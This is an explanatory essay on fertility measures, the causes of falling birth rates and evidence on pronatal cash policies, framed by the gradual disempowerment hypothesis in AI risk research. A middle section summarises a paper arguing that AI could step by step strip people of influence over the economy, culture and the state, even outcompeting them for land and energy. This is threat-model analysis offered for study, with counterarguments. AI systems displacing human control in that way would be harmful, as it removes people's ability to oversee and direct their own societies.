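# How far human fertility can be steered, and what that implies for gradual disempowerment by AI

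## What do fertility figures measure, and what is gradual disempowerment?

Demographers use "fertility" to mean the number of children people have, not their biological capacity to have them. In the 1960s, women around the world had more than five children each on average. Today they have a little over two, and most people live in countries where the average is too low for one generation to replace the last.

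In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI systems replace them in each. The hypothesis is relevant to fertility because AI may change how people work, where they can afford to live and whom they spend time with, all of which may affect whether they have children.

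### Counting births by year and by generation

The usual measure is the total fertility rate (TFR): the number of children a woman would have if she lived through the birth rates of a single year at every age. To calculate it, a statistician divides the births to women of each age by the number of women of that age, and adds up the results:

$$\text{TFR}(t)=\sum_{a=15}^{49} f(a,t)$$

Here $f(a,t)$ is the number of births per woman aged $a$ in year $t$. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College explains that the sum for the United States in 2025 adds the average number of births per woman at each age from 15 to 44 in that year. The UN series in Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total* (2024) runs to 49, which makes little difference because so few women give birth that late. The woman in the definition is hypothetical, because the sum combines the birth rates of women who are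 different ages in the same year.

Completed cohort fertility describes real women. It is the average number of children that women born in the same year have actually had by the end of their childbearing years. For women born in year $c$ the sum follows them as they age:

$$\text{CCF}(c)=\sum_{a=15}^{49} f(a,c+a)$$

The drawback is that a cohort's total is not known until its women have finished having children. Women born in 1990 turn 49 in 2039, and until then part of their total is a forecast. *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024*, by the UN demographers Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues, covers women born between 1935 and 2055, so it uses projected birth rates for the younger cohorts, the last of which have not been born yet.

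People often mistake the TFR for a forecast of how many children women will end up having. Our World in Data's *Why the total fertility rate doesn’t necessarily tell us the number of births…* (2025) warns that this mistake leads readers to misjudge both trends and policies. In a hypothetical example, every woman in a country has exactly two children. Women born before 1980 have them at 25 and 28, while those born from 1980 onward have them three years later, at 28 and 31.

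| Year | Births per woman aged 25 | Aged 28 | Aged 31 | TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2005–2007 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2008–2010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2011 onwards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In 2005, 25-year-olds start delaying their first child, so for three years the only births are the second children of women aged 28. From 2008 to 2010, the only births are the first children of women aged 28, because the 31-year-olds had their second child three years earlier. The TFR halves for six years and recovers completely in 2011. Completed cohort fertility is two throughout, but someone looking only at the TFR could mistake the delay for a collapse in fertility and credit government policy for the recovery.

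This is a timing effect, a change in the TFR that occurs because women have births earlier or later, not because they have more or fewer children in all. It also works in the other direction. If a government offers a bonus for only two years, couples who were already planning a child may have it sooner, and the TFR will rise and then fall. Real cases are less clear than the invented one because some women who postpone a birth never have it, and nobody can be sure how many during a dip.

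Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng (2012), in *New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world*, judged that annual fertility rates had fallen across rich countries largely because women were having children later, and not necessarily because they were having fewer. For years this was a good reason not to worry, but Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that cohort rates have now fallen too, partly because more women have no children and partly because mothers have fewer. They report that where cohort fertility has dropped to a low level, it has not rebounded since.

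Replacement level is the fertility at which a generation replaces itself without migration. It is about 2.1 children per woman where few children die, and higher where many do. It is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

A country's fertility can fall below replacement while its population keeps growing for decades. Suppose that each year 1,000 old people die, while 2,000 people, half of them women, reach the age of having children. If each of those women has two children, there are 2,000 births against 1,000 deaths. Demographers call this continued growth population momentum, and it lasts as long as large young generations are still having children. Momentum can also prolong a decline. After a long period of low fertility there are few potential parents, so the population keeps shrinking for a time even if fertility returns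 to replacement.

### Where fertility stands in 2026

Estimates of the global TFR differ slightly. The UN put it at 2.3 in 2024. *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, from Economics Observatory, gives 2.25 for 2023, and *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), citing World Bank data, gives 2.2 for the same year. Rounding accounts for much of the difference. The choice of replacement level matters as much as the estimate. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) summarises work by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who set the global replacement level nearer 2.2 than 2.1 to allow for higher mortality in poor countries. On that basis, they think humanity has probably just dropped below it.

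Fertility varies widely around the world average. The figures below for South Korea and Singapore come from Aris, the figure for England and Wales from the Economics Observatory, those for India and the Arab world from *The Great Filter hypothesis*, and the figure for Africa from Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). China's fertility rate was already below 1.4 in the UN figures reported in AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), and births there have dropped steeply since.

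| Place | TFR | Year |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | about 0.8 | 2025 |
| Singapore | 0.87 | 2025 |
| China | about 0.93 | 2025 |
| England and Wales | 1.41 | 2024 |
| India | 1.98 | 2023 |
| Arab world | 3.1 | 2023 |
| Africa | almost 4 | 2024 |

If a TFR of 0.8 lasted, each generation would be well under half the size of the one before. South Korea's rate has risen for two years running, but the TFR doesn't show whether Korean women will have more children in all or are only now having ones they had postponed. Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.97 in 2024 and then to its present record low. India, the world's most populous country, is now below replacement too, though it is far poorer than Singapore.

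The standard forecast, the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, has world population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN's demographers put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent ten years earlier. Population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which hold 28 per cent of the world's people. Of the growth expected up to 2054, 79 per cent, or about 1.4 billion people, comes from population momentum, the growth built into today's youthful age structure. The number of women aged 15 to 49 is expected to keep rising until the late 2050s.

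The UN normally publishes a new revision every two years, but in late October 2026 its Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship. According to The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), the UN has postponed the next edition until 2027, partly because of aid cuts. The Overpopulation Project campaigns for smaller populations, but its account of the delay fits what the UN has published.

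The delay matters because recent revisions have all moved in one direction. In 2019, as Our World in Data recounts, the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and further growth after that. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition projected a slightly lower peak in 2084. Across 37 countries, births have since fallen 1.65 million, or 9.3 per cent, short of even the latest projection, according to Aris. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. The shortfall covers only some countries, and some of the missing births may only be late, but the UN's figure is still more likely to be too high than too low. Much depends on Africa, where the UN assumes fertility will fall below three children per woman by 2050 and to nearly two by the end of the century.

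### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI concerns either deliberate misuse or a system that turns on its makers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to disaster that needs neither. They use "alignment" in a broad sense, for the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and apply it to whole economies and governments as well as to AI. Their argument has six claims:

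1. People take part in large systems, such as economies and governments, which respond to human action and shape the common future. These systems serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them aligned. One is deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is the systems' dependence on human labour and thought, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
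3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both of these holds weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did, and widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble spreads. Companies can turn economic power into favourable regulation, for instance, and regulation into more economic power.
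6. If the systems drift far enough, and together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends most on the third claim, which the state illustrates most clearly. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reasons to educate them and some reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can give their people less attention. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, every state might come to resemble a rentier state. Redistribution would not obviously help, because citizens who lived on government payments would have less leverage over the government, and it would have more over them.

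However, the case for the third claim rests largely on analogies such as oil states. No economy has ever run without human workers, so nobody can observe directly how much of the present alignment depends on them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by a careers advice organisation, restates the six claims and gives reasons for doubt. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem, provided they avoid its other dangers. AI systems that are not scheming against anyone may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe on this scale. And some versions of a world run by benevolent machines might be good to live in.

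Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, even richer than now, while their share of influence shrinks. Wages fall towards zero as a share of the economy, but dividends or a basic income support households. Elections continue, but officials depend on AI advice about which laws to pass and how to write them. The cultural comparison is with Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose art and traditions in some ways flourish more than ever within states where they are marginal. Prosperity can hide relative disempowerment for a long time. Absolute disempowerment would be obvious, because people would struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. This could happen because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because supply chains that only humans need are no longer worth maintaining.

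### What Kulveit and colleagues say about births

"Gradual Disempowerment" makes no claim about births, fertility or human population size. None of the indicators it proposes for researchers to track is demographic. They include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the depth of relationships between people and AI, and the complexity of legislation.

A few passages come close to discussing fertility. Kulveit and colleagues cite the rise of AI romantic partners, and some users' efforts to reduce the stigma around them, as evidence that machines are entering human culture, but they do not ask whether these users have fewer children. They think disempowerment could end in human extinction, but the mechanism they describe is the loss of the resources people need to live. They also use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children",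 which describes a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it, not a fall in birth rates.

*Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to an argument about population size when it discusses ideologies. It argues that in the past an ideology could do only so much harm, because it needed enough living humans to sustain it, and that an ideology spread by AI systems would not have this limit. This makes the existence of a human population a safeguard, but the paper does not suggest that five billion people would be a weaker safeguard than ten billion, and its argument does not imply it.

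In a note, 80,000 Hours cites the large growth of the human population, along with rising wealth and longer lives, as a sign that societal systems have on balance served human interests. Taken literally, that would make a shrinking population a bad sign even if every couple had as many children as they wanted. A more useful measure is the fertility gap, the difference between the number of children people say they want and the number they have. A fall in births fits the idea that systems are drifting away from human preferences much better if it widens this gap than if it leaves the gap unchanged.

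So the connection between birth rates and gradual disempowerment is an extension of the original argument, and needs evidence of its own.

### Steerability

Such evidence must first establish how far outside forces can move fertility. Steerability here means how much a given change in policy, prices, work or media changes completed cohort fertility, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a cash bonus lifts the TFR from 1.4 to 1.6 for a few years, but the women who lived through it end up having 1.52 children each instead of 1.50. The steerability is 0.02 children per woman, a tenth of what the annual figures would suggest. These numbers are invented, but Geruso and Spears conclude that pronatal policy, meaning government action to raise the number of births, can have large effects on annual data without much changing how many children women have over their lives. Cohort figures take decades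 to arrive, so researchers often have to work with annual births. A short-run effect on annual births is best read as an upper limit on the lasting effect.

Some of the forces that move fertility are deliberate. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, in the hope of more births. Others are side effects. A landlord who raises the rent and an engineer who designs a more absorbing phone are not trying to change anyone's family, though they may do so. Governments produce side effects as well. The Overpopulation Project estimates that American aid cuts to a single family-planning provider, MSI, could lead to 2.6 million additional births between 2025 and 2028, which was hardly the purpose of the cuts. (That is a count of births, so it leaves open how many of the women affected will have more children in the end.)

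A ministry that pays for births has a budget and a target, and can stop if the money achieves nothing, but no one is in charge of a side effect of the housing market or a new technology. A weak result for one kind of influence also doesn't imply a weak result for the other. Governments might find it very hard to raise fertility with money even if changes in work or courtship lower it easily. AI's influence, if it has any, would mostly be unintended.

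How strongly do policy, media, housing costs and labour markets affect how many children people have? Could AI change these factors in ways that reduce births beyond the decline already under way? If it did, would anyone notice, and could they correct it? And would fewer people mean less human control over the economy, culture and the state, or are these separate problems?

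## Why has fertility fallen?

Fertility has fallen twice, apparently for different reasons. The first was a long decline that began in parts of Europe in the nineteenth century, spread to nearly every country, and cut family size from five or six children to two or three. Researchers broadly agree that it happened because more children survived, girls went to school, women earned wages, and couples gained control over conception. The second began around 2007 in countries where families were already small, and economists disagree about its causes.

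The recent fall in fertility is a better guide than the earlier one to what AI might do. In a rich country, almost every child already survives, nearly all girls finish school and contraception is easy to get, so these older causes can't lower births much further. If AI lowers births there, it will more likely do so through the kinds of influence that have lowered them since 2007.

### The long decline

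Parents who expect to lose children have extra ones as insurance. Figures in *The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin 2025) show how much this mattered for white women in the United States. Around 1870 their TFR was 4.55, but only 3.41 of those children lived to the age of five. By 1920 the TFR was 3.17, and 2.88 survived. With the survival rates of 1920, the parents of 1870 would have needed only about 3.75 births to raise as many children as they did, so better survival can account for a little over half of the fall. It explains almost none of the later fall to 2.12 by 1935, because child deaths were already too rare for further improvement to make much difference.

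Parents don't have fewer children as soon as child deaths fall, because they need to trust that death rates will stay low. But in most of today's developing countries, births have fallen by far more than child deaths, so families are smaller.

Women's education appears in nearly every account of the long decline. Calles and Vogl find that in Latin America, women's rising education accounts for 39 per cent of the fall in the number of children women had, and for 58 per cent of the fall in surviving children. Husbands' education and the move out of farming each account for 5 to 13 per cent. These shares come from statistical adjustment, and the effect attributed to schooling may reflect other changes that came with it.

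Contraception mattered less than one might expect. American birth rates fell a long way in the nineteenth century without modern methods, and Goldin cites recent work in Burkina Faso that found modern contraceptives had only a limited effect. She concludes that the means of limiting births are never enough, because people must also want fewer children, and are not always necessary. Where reliable contraception changed American lives, its effect was mostly indirect, as women married later, studied for longer and planned careers. Coercion explains little outside China, and even there much of the fall came before the one-child policy.

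Fertility also fell because people copied one another. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021), in *Fertility and Modernity*, used the distance between languages to estimate how easily habits could pass between European regions. They conclude that the decline between 1830 and 1970 spread from French-speaking regions as a new kind of behaviour. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, find that later declines have been much faster than the early ones and have started at very different levels of income. Families therefore did not reliably become small at any particular level of income. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025), in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, find that local customs, such as those governing marriage and inheritance, can also limit how far fertility responds to economic development.

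### Children as a cost in time and money

People with more money buy more of most things, yet as countries grew richer, their people had fewer children. In 1960 the economist Gary Becker suspected that richer couples had fewer children because they knew more about contraception, but the pattern remained after that knowledge had spread.

One explanation for the fall in fertility is that women's wages rose. When a woman's wage rises, her family can afford more children, but she also loses more earnings for every hour she spends with a child. Fertility falls if the second effect is larger. This can't be the full explanation, because richer families had fewer children even where the mother had no paid job.

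Becker also argued that parents choose how much to invest in each child as well as how many to have, and that the total cost is the product of the two. Suppose a family spends $5,000 a year on each child's schooling and activities, so three children cost $15,000. If the parents decide that each child needs $15,000 a year, the third child alone costs as much as all three did before. Having another child therefore costs more for parents who want to do more for each one. If rising incomes increase the amount parents want to spend per child faster than the number of children they want, families can shrink as they get richer. Economists call this the quantity–quality trade-off.

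This explanation fits the long decline well, but Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) point out that it does much worse at explaining why fertility in rich countries has diverged in recent decades. Sweden and the United States are richer than Greece and South Korea and have higher fertility, whereas richer countries used to have lower fertility. Rich countries where more women have jobs also no longer have fewer children.

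The trade-off can still partly explain fertility in particular places. If parents spend on tutoring to keep up with other parents, each family's spending raises the standard for the rest, and families gain little overall. Goldin cites research on South Korea in which richer families have more children than poorer ones, mainly because a child's education there costs so much and parents think a good college is essential. Most rival accounts of the recent fall keep Becker's framework and add to it.

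### The recent fall and the rise of childlessness

The American general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) has fallen 22 per cent since 2007. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) attribute a large part of the fall to smartphones, and say that economic conditions, contraception, housing and childcare costs do not readily explain it. Some of the fall is among teenagers, whose birth rate has dropped by about 70 per cent since the early 1990s and is now lower than that of women in their forties.

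Postponement accounts for part of the fall, but probably not most of it. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) follow women born in successive periods and find that later cohorts have had fewer children by the same age than earlier ones. The younger women could in principle catch up, but Kearney and Levine find this difficult to imagine because the gap is now so wide and conception is much harder at later ages.

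More women are having no children at all. Completed childlessness, like completed cohort fertility, takes decades to observe, so Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi (2026), in *The Economics of Childlessness*, use a yearly measure built on the same principle as the TFR. It is the chance that a woman would never have a child if she lived through one year's rates of first births at every age:

$$\text{TCR}(t)=\prod_{x}\bigl(1-q_1(x,t)\bigr)$$

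Here $q_1(x,t)$ is the probability that a childless woman aged $x$ has her first child in year $t$. Multiplying the probabilities of not having a first child at each age gives the probability of never having one. The table shows this period measure alongside the share of women aged 25 to 39 who are married or living with a partner, from UN estimates that Baudin and colleagues also report. All figures are percentages.

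| Country | Childless, women born in 1968 | Period childlessness, 2010 | Latest period childlessness | In a couple, 2010 | In a couple, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10 | 25 | 45 (2023) | 69 | 57 |
| Japan | 26 | 30 | 37 (2023) | 66 | 60 |
| Finland | 20 | 21 | 36 (2024) | 72 | 70 |
| Spain | 16 | 24 | 34 (2023) | 69 | 61 |
| Sweden | 14 | 12 | 25 (2024) | 71 | 67 |
| United States | 13 | 14 | 24 (2023) | 68 | 66 |
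| Denmark | 12 | 14 | 23 (2024) | 73 | 68 |
| Portugal | 12 | 13 | 15 (2023) | 69 | 62 |
| Chile | 8 | 9 | 13 (2020) | 56 | 60 |

Like the TFR, this measure can be distorted by changes in when women have children, so the South Korean figure is not a forecast that 45 per cent of young women will never be mothers. But period childlessness has risen in every country Baudin and colleagues examined, and in Sweden, Denmark and the United States most of the rise came after 2010.

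Baudin and colleagues attribute much of the fall in fertility to fewer people living in couples. Most first births still happen within stable relationships, and since 1970 the share of women aged 25 to 39 living with a partner has fallen in all eleven countries in their sample, including by 35 percentage points in South Korea. The link is persuasive over fifty years but looks weaker since 2010. In Finland, the share in couples fell by only two points while period childlessness rose by fifteen. In Portugal, the share in couples fell by seven points and childlessness rose by two. The comparison is rough because the couples counted include many who already have children and the years don't match exactly. Still, fewer couples cannot be the main reason childlessness rose in Finland, where many couples must be delaying or forgoing a first child.

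Women are also childless for different reasons. Baudin and colleagues distinguish women who are infertile, who are too poor to raise a child, who would lose too much in earnings or freedom, who never find a suitable partner, or whose children have died. Nobody can observe the reason directly, and one woman may have several. A policy that helps with rent does not help an infertile woman conceive.

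### What people want from adult life

Kearney and Levine call their explanation "shifting priorities". They extend Becker's model so that each cohort of young adults makes its choices under its own social norms and with its own range of things to do. It has become easier to build a life around travel, careers, friendships, hobbies and online entertainment, and more acceptable not to have children. People also expect parents to spend more time and money on each child. A couple may like children as much as their parents did and still have fewer, because having a child now means giving up more.

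This explanation fits the cohort evidence. A recession or a rise in childcare fees affects women of all ages in the same year, whereas the American data show each cohort of women having fewer children than the one before, starting in early adulthood. The evidence that priorities have changed is weaker. *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026) cites a 2023 poll in which far more Americans considered a career or close friends important for a fulfilling life than considered children important, but a single poll can't show whether those values have changed.

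Better evidence of change comes from Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026), in *Falling Fertility*, who use two international surveys that each asked similar questions about a decade apart. Between 2012 and 2022 the average ideal number of children fell from 2.42 to 2.31. Over a similar period, the share of people who intended to have a child within three years fell from 28 to 21 per cent. Fernández and colleagues then estimated how much of each decline went with changes in particular attitudes. Three stood out:

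- More people see children as interfering with their parents' freedom.
- More people approve of mothers of young children having jobs, which accounts for a larger share of the decline among people with degrees.
- Fewer people believe that a man or woman needs children to lead a fulfilled life. This belief changed most and contributed most to the fall in intentions, especially among less-educated women.

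These results make "shifting priorities" more specific, and they suggest that the belief about fulfilment deserves more attention than complaints about combining work with family, which contributed little. However, they don't show that the beliefs came first, since someone who has decided against children or has not found a partner may well come to think that children are unnecessary for a good life. The fall in intentions may also partly reflect timing, because a couple planning a baby in five years would answer no.

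Ideal family size has also fallen too little to explain low fertility on its own. The average ideal of 2.31 children is still above replacement level and fell by less than 5 per cent in a decade. American births per woman of childbearing age fell by more than four times that proportion between 2007 and 2026. The periods and countries differ, but the comparison suggests the fertility gap has widened and many people end up with fewer children than they would like.

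*What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?* (Bradley, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) compared generations of women at the same ages and found a large drop in the desire for children only in Gen Z. The oldest members of that generation were about ten years old in 2007, when the American decline began, so their wishes cannot have started it. The paper also found that medical difficulty in conceiving or carrying a child has increased in every generation since the baby boomers. Because it compared women of the same age, later motherhood does not automatically produce this increase.

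Kearney and Levine can reasonably reply that a woman may want children throughout her twenties and still put other things first until it is too late. A more serious problem is that "priorities" can be used to explain almost any outcome. Baudin and colleagues point out that economists are wary of explanations based on changing tastes, because tastes are hard to measure and easily become a label for whatever other factors don't explain. The explanation is more useful when researchers can say what changed the priorities, and when.

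### What women can expect from men

Goldin argues that women's growing freedom to study, earn and decide when to marry lowers fertility most where men have not changed to match. An educated woman deciding whether to have a child needs to know that the father will share the work of raising it, but she can't be sure until the child is born.

Her model makes the point with very few parts. A woman without higher education earns $w$. A woman with it earns a higher wage, $w_e$, but if she has a child with a man who turns out to be undependable, she can no longer do the demanding job and her pay drops to $w$. If a fraction $p$ of men are dependable, the amount she can expect to lose by having a child is

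$$(1-p)(w_e-w).$$

Suppose the two wages are $50,000 and $30,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year if half of men are dependable, and $2,000 if nine in ten are. Education by itself need not reduce births, because the loss disappears if every father is dependable. But where men are slow to change, better careers for women make motherhood a bigger financial risk.

This helps to explain why fertility fell so much further in some countries than in others. Goldin's earlier paper, *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, compares two groups of rich countries. The group with the lowest fertility today grew very fast in the 1960s and 1970s after a long stagnation. Women's opportunities changed within a generation, while beliefs about who should look after a home changed more slowly. South Korea and Italy fit this explanation better than one based on income alone. Kearney and Levine also cite a study which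 found that couples were likely to have a child only if both partners wanted one. It also found that in countries with low fertility, the partner who didn't want a child was often the woman.

The mismatch explains the level of fertility better than the recent fall. Goldin applies it to the decades from the 1970s to the early 2000s. Since 2010, period childlessness has risen steeply in Finland, Sweden and Denmark, where men do more at home than in most countries, and the mismatch doesn't obviously explain why. In Goldin's model, a man's dependability matters only to more educated women. But the most educated American women are no longer unusually likely to be childless, according to research cited by Baudin and colleagues, perhaps because they can pay other people to do some of the work at home.

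### The fall outside the rich countries

Theories about professional careers and abundant leisure explain the fall least well in poorer countries. The journalist Thompson points out in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that fertility is now higher in Europe than in Thailand, and higher in Tokyo than in Mexico City, Bogotá or Santiago. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) report in *Terra Incognita* that poor and middle-income countries account for most of the worldwide fall, and that it has come mainly from women with less money and schooling.

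A statistical model fitted to data from 236 countries and territories from 1950 onwards divides each country's fertility into a part that follows a common worldwide pattern and a part specific to that country. The common part peaked in 1978 and has fallen since. In this model, the country-specific part drives fertility down today. It is trending downward in 219 of the 236, and none of those trends is levelling off.

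Fertility has moved in the same direction in all 219 countries, so it is natural to suspect a common cause, and the model does not rule one out. The model treats as shared only the movements that countries make together. If the same influence reached Brazil in one decade and Thailand in another, at different speeds, much of its effect could therefore appear as country-specific. *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that birth control could be such a cause, since real access to it has often lagged behind its official availability.

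Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider three popular explanations and think it is too early to choose between them. They believe smartphones have sped up the fall more than they have caused it. They also think rising house prices could raise or lower fertility, because they make owners richer and renters poorer. The third explanation is a change in preferences and norms, which they say they reach "more by elimination than by conviction".

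They then offer their own conjecture, that modernity itself is the cause. In a society of large organisations and formal qualifications, it is hard to have a third child and easy to have none. Women's position outside the home changes faster than men's position inside it, much as Goldin argues. Low fertility has spread to low-income countries because offices, exams and credentials have spread there.

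An important step in Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's argument is that nobody can have 1.8 children. If 10 women in a group of 100 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three, the average is 1.8. If half of these women had one child fewer, there might be 25 with none, 30 with one, 35 with two and 10 with three, and the average would be 1.3. A difference of at most one child per woman would turn a slow population decline into a fast one. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say it takes very little to move a cohort this far. That is true only if many people are close to undecided about having another child, which does not follow from the fact that children come in whole numbers. How many people are that close is an open question.

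The conjecture covers more of the world than its rivals do, but it is much harder to test, because it is difficult to say what a country would have to look like to count as evidence against it. It also explains the timing of the decline poorly. Sweden had large organisations, long schooling and formal credentials well before 2010. Its period childlessness that year was a little below that of women born in 1968, and has since doubled. Modernity may explain why fertility is low in so many places, but something more recent must have pushed it lower in countries that were already modern.

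### When fewer births lead to fewer births

A fall in fertility may cause further falls, whatever started it. Parents have company and advice if their friends are also raising children, but may lose some of their social life if their friends are childless. *The Empathy Channel in Fertility* (Galiani and Sosa, 2026) collects several studies of how people's decisions to have children influence those around them. In Norwegian records, a sibling having a baby more than doubles the rate at which people have a first child. American data show a similar influence among friends, strongest about two years after the friend's baby arrives, and Dutch data show it among colleagues. Such studies have to account for the fact that friends and siblings resemble each other and live through the same events, which would make their births cluster even without any influence.

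The low-fertility trap hypothesis, proposed by Lutz, Skirbekk and Testa in 2006, describes how this could work between generations. People who grow up among small families come to want small families, and then have even fewer children than they want, which lowers the ideals of the next generation. Researchers had already found ideals below replacement level in parts of Europe by then. But the averages that Fernández and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with a strong trap, because ideals have so far followed behaviour slowly and remained well above it. Fertility has been below replacement in the United States and much of Europe since the mid-1970s, and after almost fifty years the average ideal was still 2.31. It is falling, and if it kept falling at the same pace it would reach replacement level in about two decades.

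Galiani and Sosa propose a more physical mechanism, in which being around babies makes people want one, so the desire weakens as births fall and adults meet fewer infants. They cite brain scans in which photographs of infants' faces activated the reward circuits of women who had never given birth, and psychological research in which emotional responses to babies predicted "baby fever" better than weighing costs and benefits did.

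One estimate of the size of this effect comes from a model based on Becker's trade-off, with an added term that makes the desire for children depend partly on how many children are nearby. In the central case, a rise in the cost of raising children that would cut fertility by 17.4 per cent without this feedback cuts it by 20.1 per cent with it. The feedback therefore accounts for about 13 per cent of the fall, though other plausible settings give anything from 3 to 33 per cent.

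Galiani and Sosa calculate how large the effect would be if the mechanism works as they suppose, but they don't show that seeing fewer babies has lowered births. They took the strength of the mechanism from the studies of siblings, friends and colleagues, where imitation, shared advice or shared childcare could produce the same pattern. Even at the top of the range, the feedback increases the size of an existing fall by about half. The estimates don't imply a trap, in which fertility would keep falling after the original cause had stopped.

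### What each account implies for steerability

If the costs in Becker's framework still determine fertility, completed cohort fertility should respond to anything that makes children cheaper or more expensive, by an amount that depends on the size of the change. The direction of the response can be hard to predict. When women's wages fall, they give up less income by spending time with a child, but their families are also poorer, so a technology that reduced wages might raise or lower births.

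Kearney and Levine expect modest payments to achieve little, because people form their plans early and a bonus paid at 32 comes after most of the important choices. On their account, anything that alters work, leisure or social norms could change what young people expect from adult life, and such a change could have a large effect on fertility. A change in the plans of today's 15-year-olds would take more than thirty years to show fully in completed fertility.

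Goldin argues that most family policies miss the obstacle to higher fertility, which is that women can't count on fathers, or on someone providing for their children after a separation. A payment could also raise fertility in her model, by compensating mothers for this risk. In the example above, though, the payment would have to be $10,000 a year to cancel the expected loss, and far more to protect a woman whose partner proved undependable.

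The findings of Fernández and colleagues point to beliefs as an explanation, particularly the belief that a full life requires children. A government has few dependable ways to change such a belief, and many people would think it shouldn't try. Media and social circles change beliefs all the time without anyone planning it. If Bradley and colleagues are right about medical difficulty, better fertility treatment should reverse part of the fall by helping women who already want a child.

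Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are the most pessimistic. They think a small change can lower a cohort's fertility from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman, and they see nothing in an economy that would return it to 2.1. Unless society changes a lot, they expect only a small rebound as postponed births arrive, with East Asia staying near 1 and northern Europe perhaps holding at about 1.5. They add that AI could change all of this, but don't say in which direction.

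If several of these accounts are right, fertility is easier to lower by accident than to raise on purpose. That conclusion is weaker than it may appear, because researchers have often inferred the role of norms and modernity from finding that prices and incomes explain too little, without measuring what norms do. If social feedback is real, it would enlarge the effect of a push in either direction. At Galiani and Sosa's central estimate, a change that on its own raised or lowered completed fertility by 0.10 children per woman would eventually raise or lower it by about 0.12.

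## How much can governments raise or lower fertility?

Governments have used cash, childcare and force to change how many children people have, and these attempts are the most direct evidence of how far fertility can be steered. A new benefit usually starts on a known date and reaches only some families. If the reasons it reaches them are unrelated to how many children they would otherwise have had, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them with the other families. This is called a natural experiment.

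### Cash for babies

In 1988 the Canadian province of Quebec began paying parents for each newborn. By 1992 its Allowance for Newborn Children paid C$500 for a first child, C$1,000 for a second, and C$8,000 over five years for a third or later child. *Quebec's Baby Bonus* (Milligan 2002) studied the allowance using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a place with the policy to the change in places without it. Quebec's total fertility rate was well below that of the rest of Canada before the allowance, but the gap shrank from 0.29 children per woman in 1989 to 0.04 in 1996.

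Something else in Quebec might have changed at the same time, so Milligan also compared births by birth order. Between 1987 and 1993, the rate of first births, which brought the smallest payment, rose by 15 per cent in Quebec and 7 per cent elsewhere. The rate of third and later births, which brought the largest, rose by 35 per cent in Quebec and fell by 3 per cent elsewhere. A general increase in Quebecers' desire for children would not obviously have raised third and later births so much more than first births.

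Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov (2013), in *Financial Incentives and Fertility*, followed more than 300,000 Israeli women from 1999 to 2005, while the government first raised its monthly allowances for large families and then cut them. The changes altered the cost of another child by different amounts for different families. Births responded clearly to that cost and only slightly to family income. Older women responded too, which suggests that the cuts prevented some births rather than just delaying them.

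On 3 July 2007 Spain's prime minister unexpectedly announced a payment of €2,500 for every new baby, about one and a half times average monthly earnings. In May 2010, during the financial crisis, he announced just as suddenly that it would end that December. Everyone in Spain was eligible, so González and Trommlerová (2023), in *Cash Transfers and Fertility*, couldn't compare regions and relied on timing instead. Births rose from December 2007, as expected if the money persuaded some pregnant women not to have an abortion, and again from April 2008, as expected if it persuaded couples to conceive. Together the two rises came to about 3 per cent.

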